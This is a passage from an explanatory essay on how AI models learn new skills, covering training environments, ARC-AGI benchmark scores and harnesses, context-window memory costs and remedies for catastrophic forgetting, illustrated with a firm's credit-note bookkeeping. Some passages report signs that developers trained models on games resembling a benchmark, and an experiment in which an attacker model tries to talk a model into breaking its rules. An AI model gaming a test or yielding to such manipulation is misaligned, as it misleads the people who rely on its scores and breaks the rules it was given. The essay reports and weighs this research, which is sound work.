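Self-distillation suits the credit notes better than training on a bare pass or fail. The clerk could write that a C in the corner means a credit note, and a copy of the agent given her sentence would probably book the document correctly. The agent could then train on that copy's behaviour, even though its own attempts had all failed. Neither paper reports results on a fact this specific, and the method works only if the model can apply the explanation when it reads it.

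### Tasks a model can repeat thousands of times

A task can be hard to train on even if it has a good grader. Dwarkesh Patel argues that a model must also be able to attempt thousands of identical copies of the task. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents look for the same bug, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has already sued the AI firm Perplexity over a shopping tool and blocked most AI agents from its site.

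Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software than to write code. He adds that models see much less good visual material than text in pre-training and that video quickly fills the context window. Developers can build copies of websites, but this takes a lot of work, and a researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the copies are too buggy to be useful. Patel expects fast progress once AI systems can write accurate copies themselves.

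Tasks that involve the outside world are harder to copy. A developer can't rerun an election a thousand times, changing one campaign decision each time, to find out which decision won it. The developer could simulate the electorate, but a model trained that way would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

The building firm's problem is a mixture of the two. Its accounts are files, so an agent could enter the same invoice in a thousand copies of them without harming anybody, and the clerk's corrections would be used to grade its entries. If the agent also had to phone the supplier about a missing document, a developer would need to simulate the person who answers. Handling credit notes can be replayed and checked, and the obstacles to mass training on it are the cost and the lack of documents.

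### Gaps that closed quickly and gaps that didn't

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Leading models scored 3.0% in May 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026.

Progress on computer use has been slower. On OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks in desktop programs, the best model in 2024 completed about 12%, while people completed 72%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version of the test. Models took almost two years to catch up with people on OSWorld, compared with nine months for the much larger rise on ARC-AGI-2. OSWorld runs on virtual computers that a developer can copy and reset, so this progress fits Patel's argument. The scores don't measure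 how well the same models cope with live websites that change or are set up to block them.

Robotics has progressed even more slowly. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one. He concludes that the limitation is the learning method rather than the hardware. That is reasonable for jobs a remote operator can do well, though the operator brings decades of experience with physical objects. Practice on real robots is also difficult to repeat, because a thousand parallel attempts at loading a dishwasher require a thousand robots, and someone has to return the dishes to their starting positions after each attempt.

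ARC-AGI-2 was easy to train for on a large scale because a program can generate similar puzzles, check the answers exactly, and start every attempt from the same grid. In late 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, noticed that Gemini 3 matched the digits in the puzzles to the right colours, although the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC. This suggests that the model had trained on many similar puzzles. It doesn't mean that the model had memorised the answers, because the foundation doesn't publish the test puzzles and each has its own rule. Models most likely became much better at finding rules in small grids, but the scores don't measure how much of that ability carries over to other tasks, such as processing invoices.

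If each environment teaches a general skill, later gaps will take less training to fill, but if it teaches mostly its own task, the hundredth skill will take about as much training as the first. According to Patel, developers are betting that the training will generalise, and that practice in thousands of environments will produce an agent that can pick up new skills within a session. Dario Amodei told him that models trained on short contexts may get worse when they have to handle long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that the training doesn't generalise very far, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

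People who build the environments also describe limited transfer. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at Scale AI says that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits. He also sees developers' models becoming less alike as each company chooses different skills to teach. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. Companies that sell training tasks earn more if every skill needs its own tasks, so these sources have a financial interest in describing transfer as limited.

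Ord expects the same pattern. Because pre-training covers so many subjects, early models often had abilities their developers didn't know about, and he predicts fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. Millidge thinks pre-training doesn't generalise far either and only seems to because its text contains so many different tasks. If he is right, a developer could make its models look general by adding enough training environments, at least for skills someone has thought to include.

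### Dividing the cost by the number of uses

A simple division shows how much it matters whether a skill is common or rare. Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model to fill in a common tax form:

training cost per use = total training cost ÷ number of uses

A training cost of $100 million comes to $0.10 per use over a billion uses, or $100,000 per use over a thousand. Data efficiency hardly matters to the customer in the first case, because a method that needed a hundred times fewer examples and cost a hundred times less would save only about ten cents per use. In the second case, the same method would still cost $1,000 per use.

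The building firm gets four credit notes a day, or about a thousand in a working year. If each correct booking saves the clerk $5 worth of time, the repair pays for itself within a year only if it costs $5,000 or less. That amount buys between two and 25 practice tasks at the prices Barber and Denain heard, but no environment to run them in. Most of the money goes to people who prepare the examples, write the grader and test the result.

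The firm could start from an open model, which anyone may download and modify. Foody says companies can train such models further with a fraction of the resources leading developers need, and Mercor sells them the data and tests to do it. Foody also distinguishes between knowing how a task is done and knowing how one company does it. Mass training suits the first kind of knowledge. For the second, even a $20,000 repair would add $20 to each of a thousand bookings, four times what the firm saves on each.

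Some skills that each firm rarely needs are needed often across many firms. If the supplier has 2,000 customers like the building firm, they receive two million credit notes a year between them, and a $1 million repair would cost $0.50 a use over one year. To share the cost, though, the customers would have to discover that they have the same problem and let someone train on their documents.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner at which a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks both were right about the task, but that nobody would profit from building a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another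 for its next small task. He values human workers because they can learn these tasks from an explanation or from their own experience.

### Why teach so many skills in advance?

In the same essay, Patel poses a dilemma for people who expect very capable AI soon and also support the current spending on reinforcement learning. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, it is pointless to teach them web browsers and spreadsheets in advance. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI able to do nearly all knowledge work, isn't close. Developers pay consultants to teach models about slides, and Patel takes this as evidence for the second possibility, because a company wouldn't do so if it expected its model to learn this on the job.

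One answer Patel has heard is that the training is a step towards an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have been unable to solve for most of a century. He also objects that an AI researcher doesn't need to make slides for consultants. However, a developer can spend the money it makes from slides on research, so the skills it chooses to train don't show what its researchers expect to achieve.

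The other answer is that even a model that could learn a skill on the job would waste time if millions of copies each had to learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, and he counts the sharing of skills between copies as one of AI's great advantages. But he objects that people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge specific to one company.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than he suggests. Even if a developer expects models to be able to learn on the job in two years, spending $1 billion on environments now makes sense if it brings in more than $1 billion before then. The better method may also arrive late, and the environments would still be useful as tests once it does arrive.

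The second half is more convincing, because advance training can't cover a form the developer has never seen. How much this matters depends on how much of a typical job consists of such details. Patel says that people rely a hundred times a day on judgement and knowledge picked up at work, but he offers no measurement. If he is right, a model could do well on every task in its training environments and still need a few months of corrections, as a new employee does, before it could take over the building firm's accounts.

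## Learning during a session without changing the model

A new employee at the building firm would pick up its peculiarities over months of corrections. An agent with fixed weights can also learn from corrections, as long as they are in its context window. If the window could hold months of them, the firm might never need to change the weights.

### How earlier text affects later answers

Language models learn within a session through attention, a calculation that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In each of its many layers, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It then compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token. The more closely an earlier token's key matches the query, the more that token's value contributes to the result.

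Training fixes the rules for computing these lists, but the lists depend on the text. Suppose the window contains the clerk's sentence about the C that marks credit notes. When the agent reads the next form, the C in its corner matches parts of her sentence, and the values from that sentence make "credit note" a more likely reading. A wrong booking followed by her correction can have the same effect, and so can a few correctly booked examples. The agent loses all of this when the session ends.

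Notes can carry the lesson into later sessions. The simplest kind is a memory file, which the agent adds to as it works and reads at the start of each session. When the file gets too long to read in full, the software can retrieve only the relevant notes. It usually converts each note and the current document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then puts the notes that most closely match the document into the window.

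Notes can fail in ways that a clerk's memory mostly doesn't. The search may miss the right note, or the agent may write down a false rule and follow it from then on. After seeing two small credit notes, for instance, it might record that small totals are always credits. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that tries to guard against false rules by rating each entry in its memory from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule it has confirmed repeatedly. A separate program revises the memory at regular intervals and whenever the agent loses a game or finishes a level.

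### Six months of work in one window

Patel describes, but doesn't accept, the argument that better learning within a session could make weight updates unnecessary. Even if training is wasteful, it produces a model that learns quickly from whatever is in its context window. Managers often say that new employees take six months to become worth their pay. If those six months of work experience fit in the window, the model could learn the job there.

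Ten million tokens would hold six months of the employee's conversations and a good many documents, but hardly any video. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, that comes to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. Patel also says an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a recording of everything on the employee's screen would take about a billion.

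The model has to keep the keys and values of all those tokens in memory. Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, and the memory needed is:

memory per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × width of each head × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B, the model Patel uses as his example, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. With 2-byte numbers, it needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. The first 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Ten million tokens would take about 3.3 TB, more than 20 times as much as the model's weights. That would fill the memory of 41 Nvidia H100 chips for a single customer, and with ordinary attention the chips would have to read all of it to produce each new token.

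Newer designs need much less memory. This table applies several of them to the same 80-layer model:

| Design | Memory per token | Memory for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for all 64 heads | 2.6 MB | 26 TB |
| 8 key-value heads, shared by the 64 | 0.33 MB | 3.3 TB |
| 576 compressed numbers per layer, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.092 MB | 0.92 TB |
| 8 shared heads, but only one layer in four keeps the full history | 0.082 MB | 0.82 TB |
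| Compressed numbers of 1 byte each, in one layer in four | 0.012 MB | 0.12 TB |

In the last two designs, the other layers keep only the most recent few thousand tokens, which adds little to the total. Some models instead replace attention in most layers with a running summary of fixed size, so those layers use no more memory for ten million tokens than for ten thousand. Sparse attention, in which the model reads only the most relevant earlier tokens, mainly saves reading time rather than memory, because the software usually still stores the rest.

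On these figures, ten million tokens could fit on two chips instead of 41. Patel also doubts that architecture is the fundamental obstacle. However, the arithmetic shows only that the text would fit. Each of these designs either stores old text less precisely or makes some of it harder to reach, so a detail like a letter code in the corner of one form could get lost.

The building firm needs far less space. Its 300 corrected documents, at 500 tokens each, would take up 49 GB in the original 8-head design. The clerk's sentence about the letter code would take up about 7 MB, and the agent might learn as much from it as from the documents.

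### Remembering a job and being good at it

A model can have text in its context window and still use it badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that performance can drop slightly as the window fills, and Dario Amodei's remark about models trained on short contexts suggests something similar.

The best models now do very well on at least one test of long contexts. GraphWalks fills the context window with links between meaningless names, which the model must follow from a given starting point. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives scores of 99.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 98.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and just over 90% for two Anthropic models. So these models can find and connect facts scattered through a long text. The test doesn't measure whether they would do a job better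 after reading six months of records from that job.

Patel's main objection is that remembering everything is different from mastering a skill. He argues that people get better at their jobs by reducing experience to a few intuitions, and that this compression helps them generalise. He mentions people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but struggle with metaphors and abstractions. Llama 3 70B uses about 35 million times as much memory for each token in its context window as its weights have for each token of training text. The weights can therefore store only a tiny part of that text, and they tend to store what recurs.

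The 35-million-fold ratio compares storage space, not learning. A token of ordinary text contains only a few bits of new information, so most of what the window stores about it is redundant. The ratio shows that the window stores experience inefficiently, but it doesn't rule out a model forming a general rule from what is there.

Patel also thinks agents can't build up skills by leaving themselves notes. He compares it to a series of students who each try the saxophone once, write down what went wrong, and pass the notes on to the next beginner. The analogy suits skills that nobody can put into words, such as breath control. It is less convincing for bookkeeping, where a new clerk who reads what her predecessor wrote about credit notes may get her first one right. The difficult skills at the firm are those like sensing that an invoice looks wrong, which an experienced clerk may be unable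 to explain.

### Unfamiliar games as a test

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new within a session. It consists of 135 small games, and the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules the player had to work out earlier. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's description of the test, says the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the test.

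The scoring compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people needed. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula used by the official scoring program:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of moves the model made, and h is roughly the median number among first-time players who finished the level (the third-best of four or five, for example). If people needed 10 moves and the model needed 20, it scores 25%. The foundation stops a run on any level after five times the human number, or 50 moves in this example, and an unfinished level scores zero.

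Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the model finishes, so a model that finishes only the first three can get at most 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

The score reflects data efficiency, because each move gives the player a little more experience of the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking between moves carries no penalty, so the score doesn't reflect computation.

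The foundation kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished. Its claim that people can solve every game is true in that limited sense, but most individuals would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model of March 2026, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Finishing only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%, so Opus 4.6 usually failed to get even that far. The 0.50% comes from a revision in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch, the foundation compared models with the second-best of ten players, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%.

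Scores then rose quickly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and these two differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next.

### What the model keeps between moves

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison between developers, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

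OpenAI had described the problem in July. The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief comments. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 40 screens. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

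OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but the ARC Prize Foundation's own tests of Astra show the same effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. Keeping a usable history of the game therefore helped Astra more than reasoning for longer before each move.

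The weights were the same on both harnesses, so the 37-point gap comes from how the software handles memory. On the Standard harness, Astra selected what to write down but still left out or failed to use much of what it needed. Any agent that relies on a memory file has the same weakness, although a rule about credit notes is much easier to write down than the state of a moving puzzle.

The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% therefore also overstates how much the models themselves improved between March and September. The Standard score of 62.7% is a fairer comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts results that use general features available to every customer. He objects to harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format.

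On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that when a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected models to still need more exploration than people, even after they could finish the games.

This is strong evidence for one part of the case Patel describes, that expensive training can produce a system that learns some new things from as little experience as a person needs. The system still uses a lot of computation to learn them. The best run on the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

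Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did this. ARC Prize attributes the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

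The games are also tidier than most work. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. In contrast, the building firm's agent may book a credit note wrongly and get no sign of the error until the clerk checks the accounts a week later.

### Whether notes help with new tasks

In August 2026, Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, tested whether one model could learn from another's notes. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 with notes that GPT-5.6 had written. With the notes, it also produced 65,000 tokens per game instead of 195,000. The company suggests that businesses could have their best model work on difficult cases and write down what it learns, then give the notes to a cheaper model for everyday work.

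One advantage of notes over changes to the weights is that they can be handed to another model in this way. The building firm could keep its notes when it switched to another developer's model, and the clerk could read them and correct mistakes. But the notes in Agno's test came from the same public games that the smaller model then played, and a walkthrough of those games would help in the same way. The test therefore shows that a model can use another's notes, but not whether they help with a game that neither model has seen.

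The ARC Prize Foundation came closer to testing this when it hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tried them on all 25. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness seems to have helped with some new games but not others, since the game with the large improvement isn't one of the three the foundation lists. The foundation, however, concludes that such strategies don't carry over to unseen games. People designed these strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model's own notes would transfer.

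Agents can also save programs, which can perform part of a skill, while a written note only records a rule. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. It used another to check its predictions against what appeared on the screen. This partly answers the saxophone objection, because an agent can reuse a saved program without relearning that part of the skill. The building firm's agent could write a program that looks for the letter code on every form from this supplier.

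That program would be useless for a second supplier that marks credit notes with a coloured stripe. A more general note, such as "check how each new supplier marks its credits before booking anything", might help with both. Researchers could find out how often agents write such general notes by letting an agent keep notes on some suppliers, then comparing its performance on other suppliers with that of a copy that has no notes.

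## Updating a model in use without erasing old skills

If the rule about credit notes were part of the model's weights, the building firm's agent could apply it without having it in the context window. The main obstacle to adding it to the weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and it still happens in large language models.

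*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which fine-tuning on a series of tasks weakened models' specialist knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more. In another study it cites, models also became worse at following instructions and behaving safely. So a firm that teaches its agent about credit notes has to check the agent's reasoning, instruction-following and safety as well as its bookkeeping.

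### Why learning one task can harm another

A task's gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss on that task rises as the weight increases. Training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. If gB is the gradient for a new task B and h is the step size, one step changes the weights by −h × gB. If gA is the gradient for an old task A, the same step also changes the loss on A:

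change in A's loss ≈ −h (gA · gB)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Learning B also improves A if the total is positive, and makes A worse if it is negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, task A is entering ordinary invoices, and task B is entering credit notes. Let the gradients of the losses on A and B be gA = (1, 0) and gB = (−0.5, 1), and let the step size h be 0.1. A gradient descent step on B changes the weights by −h gB = (0.05, −0.1). This lowers the loss on B by about 0.1 × (0.25 + 1) = 0.125, but it raises the loss on A by about 0.05 because gA · gB = −0.5.

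If the model trains on both tasks together, the gradients add up to (0.5, 1) and the weights move by (−0.05, −0.1). The loss on A then falls by 0.05 and the loss on B by 0.075. The model learns about credit notes more slowly, but it doesn't get worse at invoices.

The formula holds only for a single small step. A model that has finished learning A is near the lowest point of A's loss, where gA is almost zero, so the first step on B does hardly any harm to A. The harm grows as further steps move the weights away from that point, because nothing in the training on B keeps them near it. Training on B can therefore look safe after a few updates even if a few hundred would damage A.

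### What the remedies cost

Replay means training a model on stored old examples together with new material. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment with models of 405 million and 10 billion weights in which mixing a little of the original text into the new text, and using a suitable step-size schedule, almost completely prevented a drop in performance on the original text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, call replay the most direct remedy but rate its storage needs as high, and note that keeping old samples can create privacy problems.

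The building firm can keep its old invoices, but it doesn't have the text that taught the model to write emails or use a spreadsheet. It could have a model generate practice material that resembles the missing text. Generating it takes more computation, and mistakes in it become part of the training.

Another remedy is to limit changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. In the example, A depends only on the first weight. If training leaves that weight alone, the step becomes (0, −0.1), the loss on B falls by 0.1 and A is unaffected. Real tasks depend on most weights to some degree, so a well-known method called elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty instead of freezing anything:

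loss = loss on B + (λ ÷ 2) × sum of Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of a weight, wᵢ* is its value after learning A, and Fᵢ estimates how much A depends on that weight. λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills, and if it is too high, the model can't learn B. The method needs no examples from A while the model learns B. Chen and colleagues class its storage needs as low, but this version stores two extra numbers for every weight, which can take as much space as two more copies of the model.

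Protecting weights works best when tasks depend on different weights. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined this in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. One copy trained to write summaries and another trained to complete code relied on largely different weights. When a single copy learned both skills in turn, the overlap increased. A penalty strong enough to protect the summarizing skill would then also limit changes to some of the weights needed for code. Liu and colleagues propose a more precise way to estimate each weight's importance and report less forgetting than with earlier methods.

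Adapters add a small set of new weights to a model and leave the original weights unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But if each skill has its own adapter, the software must choose the right one for each document, and what the model learns in one adapter can't help when it uses another. If the developer merges the adapters into the original weights, later ones can interfere with earlier ones.

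The last common remedy is to train the model on its own outputs. Fine-tuning on a person's answers also teaches the model that person's wording, which changes many probabilities unrelated to the lesson. When the model writes the answer and training only corrects it, the weights usually need to move less. Hou and colleagues report that this kind of training causes notably less forgetting. It takes more computation, because the model must write new answers throughout training, and it still needs a grader or a better-informed teacher to correct them.

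### Twenty facts in a row

The credit-note rule is a single fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can store such facts one at a time. They invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and taught 20 of them in sequence to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained a separate adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before teaching the next. They then asked the model new questions, some of which required using the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

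After learning 20 facts one at a time, the model answered questions about the first 19. It got only 1% right when the training had repeated the same sentence in two formats for each fact, and 46% right when the training had used 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

In a second experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. It answered about 8% of the questions about the first fact correctly when the later training used repeated sentences, and about 46% when it used varied examples. Surprisingly, how the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. So a poorly written update can make a model forget facts even if they were taught well.

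Other remedies helped less than varied examples. A model trained on a teacher's answers retained 13%, and one trained on the teacher's corrections to the model's own answers retained 27% or 31%, depending on the formula. These methods all used the same varied prompts, but only the teacher was given the fact. With a method that keeps successive adapters from overlapping, a model scored 46.7% on questions that required using the facts, compared with 44.4% for the same setup without the method.

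Some of the forgotten facts had left traces. O'Neill and colleagues looked at cases in which a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the sentence stating the fact still had 69% of the boost in likelihood it had gained when the model learned it. The model had kept some information about the fact but could no longer use it to answer questions. This suggests that a little retraining might bring some lost skills back.

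The method would take little work from the building firm's staff. Claude Sonnet 5, a larger model, wrote the varied examples, so the clerk would only have to state her rule in a sentence. But the trained model scored only 46%, while the untrained model scored 91%, under more lenient marking, when the fact was in its prompt. For one letter code, a note in the prompt is therefore still the better choice.

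Each update in this experiment used only the newest fact. The firm could instead discard the old adapter and train a new one on all the rules whenever the clerk adds a rule. With 24 examples each, 300 rules come to only 7,200 short texts. At 50 tokens per text, one pass over them with a model of 100 billion weights takes about nine minutes on one of the chips from the first section's example. Retraining on all the rules would keep later ones from overwriting earlier ones, though the new adapter could still harm the agent's other skills.

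### Learning from the system's own use

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether a model can improve from what happens while it is working, without anyone preparing lessons. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) used two small grid games: Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a three-by-three board with two holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six board. The models, Qwen3 versions with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, weren't told the rules. After each move, they received a description of what had happened but no score.

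The method has two stages. The model first reads records of 15 to 50 games and writes down general lessons. It then learns by self-distillation, with a copy that has read the lessons as the teacher and a copy that hasn't as the student. The improved model plays more games, writes new lessons and trains again.

In the first round of Sokoban, the model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 18.2% with the lessons in its context window, and to 21.4% once training had put them into its weights. With raw game records instead of lessons, it reached only 10.9% in the window and 7.8% after training. On Frozen Lake, the smallest model went from 7.3% to 23.8% with its own lessons in the window, and to 31.1% after training. It reached only 22.7% after training with lessons written by a larger model, which Dong and colleagues attribute to strategies too advanced for the small model.

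Training can improve on a note, but the games are a very easy test, and the scores are low. If the start and goal of Frozen Lake stay in opposite corners, as in the standard game, two holes can be arranged in only 21 ways. The 128 test boards would then have to repeat some layouts, and the model had probably practised on most of them. Dong and colleagues checked for forgetting with one general test of following instructions, and the model stayed close to its original score. The model trained on the same game in every round, so the experiment didn't test whether learning a second game would erase the first.

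In *CLaaS* (June 2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to follow a complicated set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. The training used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and Qwen3-8B played each one only once, as an agent at work would.

A program checked whether the model had kept to the rules, and the system stored each attempt in a replay buffer. One chip ran the model while a second trained an adapter on random samples from the buffer, and the system regularly loaded the latest adapter into the running model. The researchers compared models trained with three different methods to an untrained model and to one that had examples from earlier scenarios in its context window.

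| Method | Success on scenarios still to come | Success on all scenarios at the end | Forgetting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Examples in the context window | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The reinforcement-learning methods REINFORCE++ and PPO rely on scores, while self-distillation here also uses written feedback. Forgetting is the average drop from the model's best score on an earlier group of scenarios to its final score on that group.

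The 61.2% better reflects what the model had learned, because it measures scenarios the model hadn't trained on yet, while the 75.2% includes scenarios from its training. Even so, more than doubling the success rate with at most 100 experiences is the strongest evidence among these studies that a model in use could fill a gap quickly. Reusing stored attempts was important. With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the system kept each attempt for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50 because the attempts came from an increasingly outdated version of the model.

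All the measures concern one skill, though, so they wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at writing or arithmetic, or had started refusing reasonable requests. The comparison with the context window is also weak, because the model did no better with examples of earlier attacks than without them. A short written lesson about the attacker's tricks might have done better.

### Different changes need different updates

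*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares methods that change a model's context with methods that change its weights, testing eight in total on Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE keeps a growing list of lessons. Others fine-tune the model, train it by reinforcement learning, or compress material into a small block that the model can load. Most of the tests provide about 500 training examples at each stage.

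In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions. GEPA raised the model's finance score by almost 40 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. The most stable method was self-distillation fine-tuning, which uses the previous version of the model as a teacher to keep the new version's behaviour close to what it was before. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

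The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Staying close to earlier behaviour was a handicap in this test, because the model had to replace outdated answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning seemed to do badly on both changed and unchanged facts. Its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best weight-changing method was GRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each question. It gained 1.6 points out of 100 on average and 6.2 at best.

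A cleaned-up version of the test removed edits that had changed only the wording or format, and it gave partial credit. In this version, training no longer damaged knowledge of unchanged facts, but most of the learning also disappeared. Ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation fine-tuning scored about the same as the untrained model, while GRPO reached about 0.22 in the last month and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers rose from 0.17 to 0.22. Each month had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. If the two sets were separate, as those figures suggest, the training never stated the tested facts, which could explain why scores changed so little.

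In the third test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The test went through the years 2015 to 2020 in order. This time, GRPO and the prompt-based methods got worse on future years, probably because they learned chance patterns in the current year. Self-distillation fine-tuning reached about 62% on future years. But that score comes from the end of the test, when only one future year was left, with 50 test reports, so it has a standard error of about seven percentage points and could be luck.

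In a final test, agents carried out chains of actions in web apps, such as creating an email label, renaming it, and using it. Giving a 32-billion-weight model a list of lessons raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on more than 1,200 recordings of the larger model's successful runs raised its rate from zero to 40.0%. Both models did much worse on ten-step chains, where the fine-tuned model succeeded 6.7% of the time.

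The study concludes that no single method suits every kind of change. The overall pattern makes sense, since keeping a model near its old behaviour protects old skills but makes the model harder to correct, while training it to follow the latest rewards helps it adapt faster but also makes it learn more noise. But the tests are small and use small models, and the individual rankings could easily change with another model.

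The building firm would need both kinds of update. When the agent learns a new supplier's form, everything else should stay the same. If the supplier replaces its letter C with an R, the agent has to drop an old rule, and a method that keeps the model close to its previous version could preserve it.

### How many examples and updates the methods needed

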